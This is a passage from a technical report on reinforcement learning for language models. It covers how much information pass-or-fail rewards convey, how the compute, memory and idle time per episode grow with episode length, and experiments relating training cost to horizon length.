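For a pass-or-fail reward with a fixed baseline, B is 2 and the limit is one bit, regardless of the model's size or the episode's length. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode.

The company, an AI developer, tested a consequence of this limit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and its rank is their width. A lower-rank adapter has fewer parameters, so it can store less. If rewards convey little information, even a rank-1 adapter should be able to store everything the model learns from them.

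Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could convey at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the model's weights. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In a larger reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen3-8B, which used harder problems and a length cap of 8,192 tokens, adapters of different ranks and full training gave almost identical results.

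These results fit the one-bit limit but are weak evidence for it. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could have stored 6 million bits, so it would still have been large enough if each episode had conveyed ten bits. Adapters can fail for reasons other than capacity. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% on difficult mathematics problems, while adapters of rank 128 and 256 scored below 5%. Those runs used a single random seed.

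### How many bits a skill requires

A reward reveals at most one bit about the task, but the resulting update can affect behaviour on many other tasks. Suppose a model sometimes checks its answers and gets higher rewards when it does. Making this habit more common could improve its answers to thousands of problems that never appeared in training. If a model already has a million strategies, 20 bits are enough to identify one of them.

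Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed that a useful change to a model can be very small. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and reached 91% accuracy by changing only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised training with the same number of parameters reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store many irrelevant details of the example solutions, whereas rewards help separate the useful features from the rest.

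The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for a total of 90,000 episodes. At one bit per episode, the rewards could have conveyed up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits that the trained parameters could store. If every episode had provided one useful bit, 208 episodes would have been enough, so the one-bit limit explains very little of why the run used 90,000.

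The size of the improvement is less clear, because Morris and colleagues give the model's initial accuracy on GSM8K as 76% in their text and 88.2% in their results table. The gain was therefore either about 15 points or less than 4. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the table shows the average score rising from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trainable. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer answers.

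Tan and colleagues measured stored information more directly. They trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised learning or GRPO, and both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how much better each adapter predicted the answers to its training problems than to unseen ones, and subtracted the corresponding gap for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised learning had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO about 57. Much of what supervised learning stored was therefore unnecessary for reaching that accuracy. The method measures only memorisation of individual examples, so it doesn't show how many bits the skill of addition required.

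Supervised learning had a clear advantage when the model had to learn new facts. In a second task, Tan and colleagues tested whether the model could learn arbitrary codes, which it could produce only from memory. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. An eight-digit code contains only about 26 bits, but there are about 90 million possible codes, and a pass-or-fail reward provides almost no information until the model guesses the right one, which it never did. In a blogger's small experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, memorising one of N values similarly took on the order of N episodes with pass-or-fail rewards, but a roughly constant number with supervision.

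*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay marked as speculative, proposes that reinforcement learning works so well on language models because the few bits that rewards provide all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from pretraining text is irrelevant to any particular task. According to the essay, reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. However, one step can contain many episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, trained on 512 episodes per step, so ten steps could convey up to 5,120 bits. The shortage of bits is still real, according to the essay, and reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

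Ord offered a different explanation as an untested hypothesis. He suggested that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills well but doesn't make models more capable in general. DeepMind's early Atari agents, for example, became extremely good at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, the shortage of information would mainly weaken performance outside the areas that developers train on.

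### Rewards that carry more information

A reward with more than two possible values can convey more than one bit. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory convey 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few. Intermediate checks can add more. If an episode has ten independent checks and the model passes each half the time, they provide up to ten bits. If the number of checks grows in proportion to episode length, the information per token need not fall. A teacher model that scores every token can provide an even denser signal.

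*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. One required an exact match with the reference answer, and the other two gave partial credit. The exact-match reward gave the worst results with every random seed, even when exact matches were the measure of success. This fits the idea that partial credit conveys more information, but the study covered only one model, one training corpus and three seeds, and didn't establish why partial credit worked better.

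### From bits to training cost

Suppose a model needs b bits from pass-or-fail rewards to reach some level of skill, and each episode has L tokens. The one-bit limit then implies

tokens generated ≥ b × L / h(p)

If b is 1,000 and the pass rate stays at 50%, training takes at least 10 million tokens with 10,000-token episodes and at least a billion with million-token episodes. This supports Cotra's proportional rule as a minimum, provided that b and p don't change with episode length. Ord's argument gives good reason to think that each bit of reward information takes more tokens to obtain as episodes get longer, but the number of tokens needed to learn a capability also depends on how many bits it requires and how efficiently training uses them.

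Training can take far more episodes than the minimum. Morris and colleagues used hundreds of times more episodes than the stored change would require at one bit per episode, and noisy gradients could widen that gap for longer episodes. Performance also has to be measured separately from information. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when answering takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

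A model may also need only a few bits from long episodes. Suppose it learns 1,000 bits from 1,000-token episodes and then needs ten more from million-token episodes. At a 50% pass rate, the first stage takes at least 1 million tokens and the second at least 10 million. Learning all 1,010 bits from the long episodes would take at least 1.01 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as the two stages combined.

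## Compute accounting: the cost of one longer episode

The calculations so far have assumed that computation per token is fixed, so an episode ten times as long needs ten times as much computation. For a typical large model, this is nearly right up to about 10,000 tokens but badly wrong by 100,000, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Long episodes also use more memory and can leave processors idle while the last few episodes finish. The resources used per episode can therefore grow faster than its length, even if the number of episodes stays the same.

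### Arithmetic per episode

A model takes about 2N FLOP to process one token, where N is the number of active parameters, because it uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. All parameters are active in a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

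Attention adds to this cost. It is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and it compares the current token with every token before it. In a model with n layers and width d (the number of values that represent a token), a token that follows t others takes about 4 × n × d × t FLOP of attention. Over an episode of L tokens, t averages L/2, so the total is

forward FLOP ≈ 2NL + 2ndL²

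For a dense model with 32.5 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, a forward pass over L tokens takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × L + 6.6 × 10⁵ × L² FLOPs.

| Episode length | FLOP for parameters | FLOP for attention | Total | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹³ | – |
| 10,000 tokens | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 11 times |
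| 100,000 tokens | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 18 times |
| 1 million tokens | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | 55 times |

In terms of Cotra's formula, F, the computation per subjective second, rises with H instead of staying constant.

After generation, the trainer computes how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training software usually repeats the forward pass too, because generation software doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Together with generation, this brings the total to about four forward passes, or 8N FLOP per token excluding attention. Training multiplies the compute for short and long episodes by the same factor, so a 100,000-token episode still takes 18 times as much as a 10,000-token one.

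For the example model, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters once a token has about 50,000 others before it. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, but only about 5,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its stored context to save memory, so attention takes more arithmetic during generation. At the 5,000-token figure, lengthening an episode from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would multiply the arithmetic of generation by 55. The learning pass avoids most of the arithmetic added by compression because the trainer can decompress the context first.

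Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose episodes averaged about 4,000 tokens. It counted 4 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token, including 2 for attention, and another 4 for the backward pass. That makes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per episode. The attention figure is probably a little high, because a token in a 4,000-token episode has an average of 2,000 tokens before it.

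### Memory and speed

Generating text uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Software compensates by generating many episodes at once, so that each reading of the weights is used for all of them. But the GPU also has to store intermediate values for every earlier token of every episode (the key-value cache), so fewer episodes fit in memory at once when they are longer.

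If the example model stores 2,048 two-byte values per layer for each token, each token takes about 0.26 megabytes across all layers. Two 80-gigabyte GPUs have about 95 gigabytes free after loading the weights, which is enough to hold 36 episodes of 10,000 tokens at once, but only three of 100,000.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) works out how episode length, L, affects generation speed under simplified assumptions. If memory limits the number of simultaneous episodes, the number of tokens a GPU generates per second falls in proportion to 1/L, and the time per episode grows in proportion to L². GPU time for generation could then rise up to a hundredfold when an episode grows from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, although the amount of arithmetic rises only 18-fold.

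Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a length cap of 24,000 tokens. Each step of 1,024 episodes took 248.5 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about two GPU-seconds per episode. During generation, each GPU produced 6,000 tokens per second. This required about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, excluding attention, which is roughly 2% of an H100's peak. Dividing a training run's FLOP by the peak speed of its chips would therefore greatly underestimate the GPU time needed.

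Longer episodes also take more time because a model writes one token after another. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 according to Epoch AI, 10,000 tokens take a little over three minutes and 100,000 take 33 minutes. Epoch AI estimated that generation for R1-Zero could have taken seven or eight days at this speed, with about 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens. The same number of rounds at 100,000 tokens would take half a year.

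Adding GPUs speeds up episode generation less than proportionally. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and increased the number of GPUs generating episodes from 16 to 24. This 50% increase cut generation time by only 10.3%, because each GPU handled fewer episodes but still had to read all the weights. They estimated that even with unlimited GPUs, generating a batch would take 216 seconds, longer than the 164 seconds needed to train on it.

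### Waiting for the longest episodes

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every episode in a batch before it updates the model, so a few very long episodes can keep most of the hardware idle. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 50% to 76% of the total step time for Qwen3-14B running on four engines, each a separate copy of the model. The share was highest on workloads with long responses.

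| Workload | Median length (tokens) | 99th percentile (tokens) | Engine time idle | Generation time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool chosen to produce stragglers | 40 | 395 | 33% | 30 s |
| Multimodal, ordinary | 101 | 1,116 | 31% | 58 s |
| Coding agent | 68 | 1,607 | 31% | 77 s |
| Multimodal, long-tailed | 77 | 2,664 | 17% | 90 s |
| Mixed tasks | 366 | 6,269 | 25% | 238 s |
| Competition mathematics | 5,434 | 8,192 | 18% | 645 s |

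Generation time rises with the 99th percentile in every row. It follows the median less closely. The ordinary multimodal workload has a higher median than the long-tailed one but takes a third less time. The six workloads also differ in prompts and total tokens, so this comparison can't establish whether the longest responses cause the differences in generation time. However, Gholipour and colleagues found that the longest single response set the minimum time in every workload, and that steps usually finished within 1% of that minimum. A scheduler that knew every response's length in advance was no more than 0.2% faster.

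The idle share depends on how uneven episode lengths are, so it doesn't necessarily rise with average length. The mathematics workload has by far the longest typical responses but one of the lowest idle shares, because its length cap cuts off the longest responses. If every episode became ten times longer and the relative spread stayed the same, idling should still add the same percentage to GPU time. GPU time rises faster if a higher cap lets a few episodes run far longer than the rest. *BatchGen* (2026) describes such a case, in which the last eight or fewer sequences, each over 40,000 tokens, took 30% to 80% of generation time. During that period, there was at most one active sequence for every two GPUs.

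### Asynchronous training and partial rollouts

Developers can reduce the waiting by letting the trainer learn from finished episodes while others continue. In this asynchronous setup, some episodes come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that simple synchronous training causes severe GPU idling during long agent episodes, which led the model's developers to adopt an asynchronous system. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), an asynchronous system kept GPUs 93% busy on average, compared with 45% for veRL, a widely used training framework.

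A partial rollout instead pauses an unfinished episode when the model is updated and resumes it with the new weights. This adds computation, because the stored context was computed with the old weights and the model has to reprocess the whole episode so far. *LoongSage* (2026) reports that partial rollouts alone made training steps 1.19 times as fast. Adding asynchronous training brought the total time saved to 22–26%.

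*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rereading by keeping several versions of the model in use, so that each episode finishes under the version that started it. The paper compares this with synchronous training on Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same dimensions as the example model above. On 64 GPUs, the time spent only on generation fell from 14.9 to 1.8 minutes per step, or from 65% of the step to 12%. The whole step was 1.56 times as fast as with synchronous training and 1.18 times as fast as with partial rollouts. On 128 GPUs, throughput was 2.12 times that of synchronous training.

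Hu and colleagues report that the system also sped up generation in production. For a model with about 500 billion parameters, 4,096 accelerators and responses of up to 64,000 tokens, generation became 3.6 times as fast on mathematics and tool-assisted reasoning, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. At that scale, they compared their method only with synchronous training, which loses the most time to waiting.

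Asynchronous training lets the trainer proceed, but the engines that generate episodes can still have uneven workloads and sit idle. In one of the workloads that Gholipour and colleagues measured, the idle share of those engines rose from 17% to 22% when data could be one step old, and to 27% at two steps. Old data can also slow learning. Hu and co-authors found that allowing three model versions instead of one led to somewhat slower convergence. If updates continue at the same pace, a longer episode spans more of them, so its data is older when it reaches the trainer. Extra training steps could then use up some of the hardware time saved.

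Another option is to stop the slowest episodes. Gholipour and colleagues moved other work away from engines with slow responses and ended a response early once enough other attempts at the same prompt had finished. This cut the full step time by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks. Training reward stayed comparable over 300 steps, but a model trained this way may still learn less about problems that need unusually long answers. Hu and colleagues object to discarding long episodes for this reason and argue that they contain the most valuable reasoning. Redistributing the slow episodes over idle GPUs keeps them all but saves less time. *BatchGen* reports a 5% to 10% reduction in generation time from combining this method with lower-precision arithmetic.

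### Discarded groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops uninformative groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This makes the updates more useful, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the trainer identifies these groups only after spending compute to generate them.

The extra cost depends on the pass rate p and the group size G. On average, filling a batch with useful groups multiplies the number of episodes by

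1 / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With eight attempts per prompt, the factor is about 1.01 at a pass rate of 50%, 1.8 at 10%, and 13 at 1%. The formula doesn't include episode length, so longer episodes affect the factor mainly if they also lower the pass rate. If a tenfold increase in length also lowers the pass rate from 50% to 10%, a useful group takes about 18 times as much compute, before counting the extra compute for attention.

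*ProRL Agent* (2026) argues that this kind of filtering is especially difficult for agents, because their episodes take a lot of compute and finish at different times. Discarding unfinished episodes at the end of a batch wastes more data, so its system keeps refilling the queue of tasks. Other methods try to identify useless groups sooner. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* screens prompts before generation starts, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway through when it seems likely to end with identical rewards. A fair comparison of these methods has to count every episode generated, not only those used in the update. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) does this for web agents.

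### Additional costs for agents

An agent reads much more than it writes, because each tool call adds a result to the context that the model has to process before it can act again. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. If the software caches the processed context between turns, the model processes 40,000 tokens in total. Without the cache, the model has to reprocess the whole context at every turn, for a total of 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens.

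Even with the context stored, reading accounts for most of the tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured a stretch of generation on SWE-bench with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Reading made up 96.7% of the tokens but only 26.5% of the time, and writing made up the rest. Reading and writing a token take similar amounts of arithmetic, but a GPU can read many tokens in parallel, so writing a token took about 80 times as long as reading one. Neither the total number of tokens nor the number written is a reliable measure of an agent episode's GPU time by itself.

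Agents also wait for their tools. In *ObsSpec* (2026), waiting for commands to run took up 47.1% of an agent's time on terminal tasks. The system predicts what a tool will return so the model can start its next action early, which reduced the total time by up to 14.2%. By contrast, in Amazon's software-engineering runs, described in *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the sandbox (the isolated computer environment in which an agent works) spent 74% to 91% of its lifetime waiting for the model.

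Failures can greatly increase tool time. *RollArt* (2025) compared successful training iterations with iterations in which some environments timed out. In the iterations with timeouts, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took up 78% of generation time.

Running the environments seems to cost much less than running the GPUs. Yan and colleagues recorded 3.1 million sandboxes from 122 training runs over two weeks. For three of the four groups of runs, they estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as GPUs at list prices. The range depends on whether one allocates the cost of shared machines according to the processors or the memory that each sandbox requested. Tasks that require a complete desktop or phone system would cost more.

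One reason for the low cost is that idle sandboxes can share machines. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system with about 160 nodes and 30,000 processor cores that serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. About 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, so a single node could hold as many as 3,200 of them. The typical sandbox lasted 15 to 17 minutes, but the longest 1% lasted more than three hours. Each sandbox keeps its files and memory until the episode ends, so this part of the cost should grow roughly in proportion to the episode's duration.

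Environments can cost more in idle GPU time than they cost to run. In Amazon's asynchronous runs, the GPUs assigned to learning spent 65% to 78% of each step waiting for data. For some of these waits, Yan and colleagues identified the episode whose completion ended the wait. Running the tests that determine the reward took 8% to 11% of step time with one set of tests and 38% with two, while obtaining a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9%.

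### Keeping the context short

Better scheduling reduces waiting, but the attention term still grows with the square of length. Sparse attention reduces this term by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, and linear attention does so by replacing the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. If seven out of every eight layers in the example model used linear attention, and those layers' attention took negligible compute, going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would multiply the arithmetic by about 11 instead of 18. Aghajohari and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading models that mixed types of attention still had some layers with full attention, so their compute still grew quadratically at sufficient length.

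A model can also shorten its context by writing a summary and continuing from that. InftyThink works this way, and *InftyThink+* (2026) trains this iterative reasoning with reinforcement learning. A related method, Delethink, needs no separate summary. Aghajohari and colleagues had the model think in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deletes everything except the problem and the last 4,000 tokens before the model continues. Each chunk after the first adds 4,000 new tokens, so five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of thinking. The reward still depends on the final answer, so the model can learn to write down what it will need later.

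With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Delethink matched or exceeded ordinary training at the same 24,000-token cap. The time per step fell only from 248.5 to 215 seconds. Generation became faster, but the learning pass took 80 seconds instead of 70 because the model has to process the carried-over text twice. For this model, Delethink can be slower than ordinary training below about 32,000 tokens. Its advantage grows with length. At an average of about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without. They based this estimate on the measured time of single training steps and did not carry out both runs.

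The break-even point comes at a longer episode length for larger models, because their parameters account for more of the arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter example, generating 100,000 tokens in chunks would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the 1.3 × 10¹⁶ needed without chunking. At a million tokens, chunking would reduce the arithmetic by about four-fifths. It would save memory at much shorter lengths, because the stored context would never exceed about 8,000 tokens plus the problem.

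Chunking depends on the model's ability to continue from a small amount of text. Aghajohari and colleagues found that chunks of 4,000 tokens worked nearly as well as 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 gave lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, almost matched its normal performance with 16,000-token chunks without being trained to work this way. Crosswords were harder because the model can lose words it has already found when the software deletes earlier text. The researchers did not train any of the larger models this way, so the measured training savings come from a single small model working on mathematics.

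## Controlled experiments that vary episode length

The most direct test of Cotra's rule would be to train copies of one model on one kind of task, vary only the episode length, and measure how much training each copy needs to reach the same score. Few experiments come close to this. Some researchers have changed the horizon in the learning algorithm. Others have made the task longer, which forces the model to do more, or raised the cap on how much the model may write or do, which allows it to do more but doesn't require it.

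### A toy task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, in 2023, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At every step a small network sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each answer affects only its own reward. They varied the horizon h from 1 to 256, where h is the setting from their variance proposition that determines how far back credit extends.

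Hilton and colleagues varied the network from 1/64 to 8 times its default number of parameters, trained each version for about 34 million steps, and counted the steps it needed to reach 99% accuracy. As the proposition predicts, the count was close to a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon h, so at short horizons it grew less than proportionally. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as h rose, which they tentatively attribute to poorly tuned settings.

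The experiment measures only one drawback of a long horizon, the noise from crediting answers with unrelated rewards. Its steps are independent, and random guessing succeeds a tenth of the time, so exploration is not a problem. These simplifications probably make long horizons seem to need less data than they do in real tasks. But the network is not pretrained, and pretraining is the main reason long horizons might need little extra data for a language model.

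Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Compute-efficient training took about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on MNIST with h = 1, for a model of the same size. Training is compute-efficient when it divides a given amount of compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best result. They consider Dota's longer horizon a plausible reason for the difference, but the tasks also differ in what the model sees, what it has to learn, and the type of network. Large differences can arise even when the horizon is the same. Hilton and colleagues cite earlier work on generative models in which small images took about 20 times as much training as text, although every prediction in both cases gets immediate feedback.

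### What the results implied for Cotra's formula

Hilton and colleagues concluded that their results supported Cotra's treatment of the horizon, with a correction for the fixed amount. In the toy task, a longer horizon eventually multiplied the compute required by the same factor at every model size. It didn't seem to change how quickly the data requirement grows with model size, although the larger networks weren't trained enough at long horizons to measure this precisely.

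That growth rate is the exponent α in Cotra's formula, which she set at 0.8 in her worked example. Across their environments, Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power x, with x between about 0.4 and 0.8. Since compute is proportional to model size times data, the data requirement grows as model size to the power 1/x − 1, which puts α between about 0.25 and 1.5. A model a thousand times larger would need about 6 times as much data at the lower value and about 32,000 times as much at the upper. Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally, and said careful measurement might give x = 0.5, and so α = 1, in every domain.

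In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the same relationship with more careful tuning. They trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, with compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. They tuned batch size and learning rate at small budgets and extrapolated the trends to larger ones. The best model size, measured in FLOP per frame, grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. By the same conversion, data grows as model size to the power of about 1.3, faster than Cotra assumed.

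Zheng and colleagues measured performance by comparing agents' scores on the same game levels and converting the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The trend was steady enough to guide a 10¹⁹-FLOP run that set a record on Craftax. But the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with the compute budget, and they argue that scaling laws shouldn't be expected in every environment. The study does not test H because they held the length of each rollout fixed and enlarged the batch by running more copies of the game.

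### Deeper reasoning problems

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules about made-up properties, and the model has to pick which of four conclusions follows from them. A problem's depth is the number of inference steps in the longest chain of its proof. For each maximum depth D, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on problems of every depth up to D and counted the updates T until it solved 90% of unseen problems from the same mixture.

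The number of updates T grew as a power of depth D, T ∝ D^γ, which fitted better than an exponential curve. The exponent γ depended on the logic. In the simplest version, rules have the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". Richer versions add, in turn, rules with several premises ("and"), negation, alternatives ("or"), and rules that apply to anyone.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Updates when depth doubles | Tokens if episodes also double in length |
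|---|---|---|---|
| If–then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 4.1 times |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 6.4 times |
| With "and" and "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 6.8 times |
| All operators, with rules for anyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 12 times |

The last column is calculated rather than measured, assuming that every update uses the same number of episodes and that the length of the model's output grows in proportion to proof depth. Under these assumptions, even the simplest logic follows the quadratic rule from the credit-assignment example, and the others scale worse. Cotra's formula, which assumes a constant number of episodes, would give γ = 0.

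Depth is an imperfect measure of length, however. A rule with two premises splits the proof into two branches, each of which may split again, so the number of facts in a proof can grow much faster than its depth. Some of the increase in γ may therefore reflect larger proofs. Wang and colleagues report that the ordering of the logics held up when they checked for such confounders, but the ordering alone doesn't determine how each exponent would change if they measured length in facts or tokens. The range of depths is also narrow, with a maximum of 14 in training problems for the richest logic, which is too low to predict what would happen at 100.

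The training mixture affected the exponent about as much as the logic did. With "and" rules, training only on problems of the full depth gave γ = 2.36, compared with 1.70 for the usual mixture and 1.33 for a curriculum that raised the depth gradually. At these exponents, doubling the depth would take 5.1, 3.2 and 2.5 times as many updates, respectively. Wang and colleagues found that, without the curriculum, models trained on deeper problems took longer to start writing long chains of thought. Some of the extra updates therefore seem to be needed before this useful behavior appears, which fits the theoretical argument that exploration becomes harder as tasks get longer.

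The choice of algorithm mattered less. Plain GRPO gave γ = 2.05 on the same problems, and GSPO, which adjusts for outdated data at the level of whole responses, gave 1.65. These exponents may understate the difficulty of open-ended tasks. A model that guesses among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so most groups of attempts contain a success, however deep the problem. Guessing doesn't help in this way when the model must write a program or proof, so the data needed for those tasks could rise exponentially with length.

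### Longer caps on mathematics problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a length cap at much larger compute budgets in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run. For most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 problems per batch and 16 attempts at each. They compared their usual cap of about 14,000 tokens (12,000 for thinking and 2,000 for the written solution) with a cap of about 32,000.

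They summarise each run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Raising the cap lowered B and raised C_mid, so learning was slower at first, but it also raised A. With enough compute, the run with the longer cap overtook the other on held-out problems and on separate benchmarks. A curve fitted to the first half of the longer-cap run correctly predicted the rest.

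Whether a longer cap increases the training needed to reach a fixed score therefore depends on the score. The table shows this for two invented curves that both start at a pass rate of 30%. The shorter cap has A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000 and B = 2. The longer cap has A = 65%, C_mid = 4,000 and B = 1.6.

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours, shorter cap | GPU-hours, longer cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,800 | 4,800 |
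| 59% | 10,800 | 10,700 |
| 59.5% | 15,400 | 11,400 |
| 62% | out of reach | 17,600 |

Training with the longer cap takes 70% more resources to reach 50%, but fewer to reach a level just below the shorter cap's ceiling. Above that ceiling the two can't be compared, because the shorter cap never gets there. Since the two curves have different ceilings, a single ratio, such as twice the resources for twice the length, can't describe how they differ.

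Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so their slower start doesn't show that the model needed more episodes, as each episode may have taken longer. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) gives an idea of how much compute a higher cap alone can add. It reports that 100 updates of models with 1.5 billion parameters took 64 hours with a cap of 16,000 tokens and 34 hours with 8,000, both on four machines with eight H100 GPUs each. With a cap of 4,000, they took 80 hours on one machine. Assuming that this machine also had eight GPUs, an update took about 20 GPU-hours with the highest cap, 11 with the middle one and 6 with the lowest. Quadrupling the cap only roughly tripled the compute per update, probably because many responses ended before they reached it. The figures don't show how many updates each cap needed for the same score.

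Factors other than episode length also affect the ceiling in these experiments. Three repeated runs by Khatri and colleagues, all at one cap, gave values of A within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between caps could be due to chance. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier version of their method from 0.52 to 0.61. A numerical fault could therefore produce a ceiling that has little to do with episode length. When the model runs out of thinking tokens, their software inserts a sentence telling it to answer, so unfinished reasoning can still earn a reward.

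A higher cap does not always help much. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), increasing the cap from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the same data raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.0% to 44.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that length matters, but the gain is small and one of the five scores fell. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with several methods of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. Khatri and colleagues' result may hold only until the cap exceeds what the model can use.

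Short caps on response length can also make early comparisons between algorithms misleading. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) cut the cap from 20,480 tokens to 4,096 for GRPO and for SDPO, a self-distillation method that tends to produce shorter reasoning. SDPO improved quickly at first, probably because more of its responses fitted within the limit. GRPO improved more slowly, but eventually matched SDPO in training and did better on two mathematics competitions.

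### More turns for agents

For agents, the cap is usually on the number of turns. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under caps from 10 to 80 turns. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and shopping, and BFCL, a test of multi-turn function calling. An agent that reaches the cap before finishing gets no reward, so a very low cap makes some tasks impossible.

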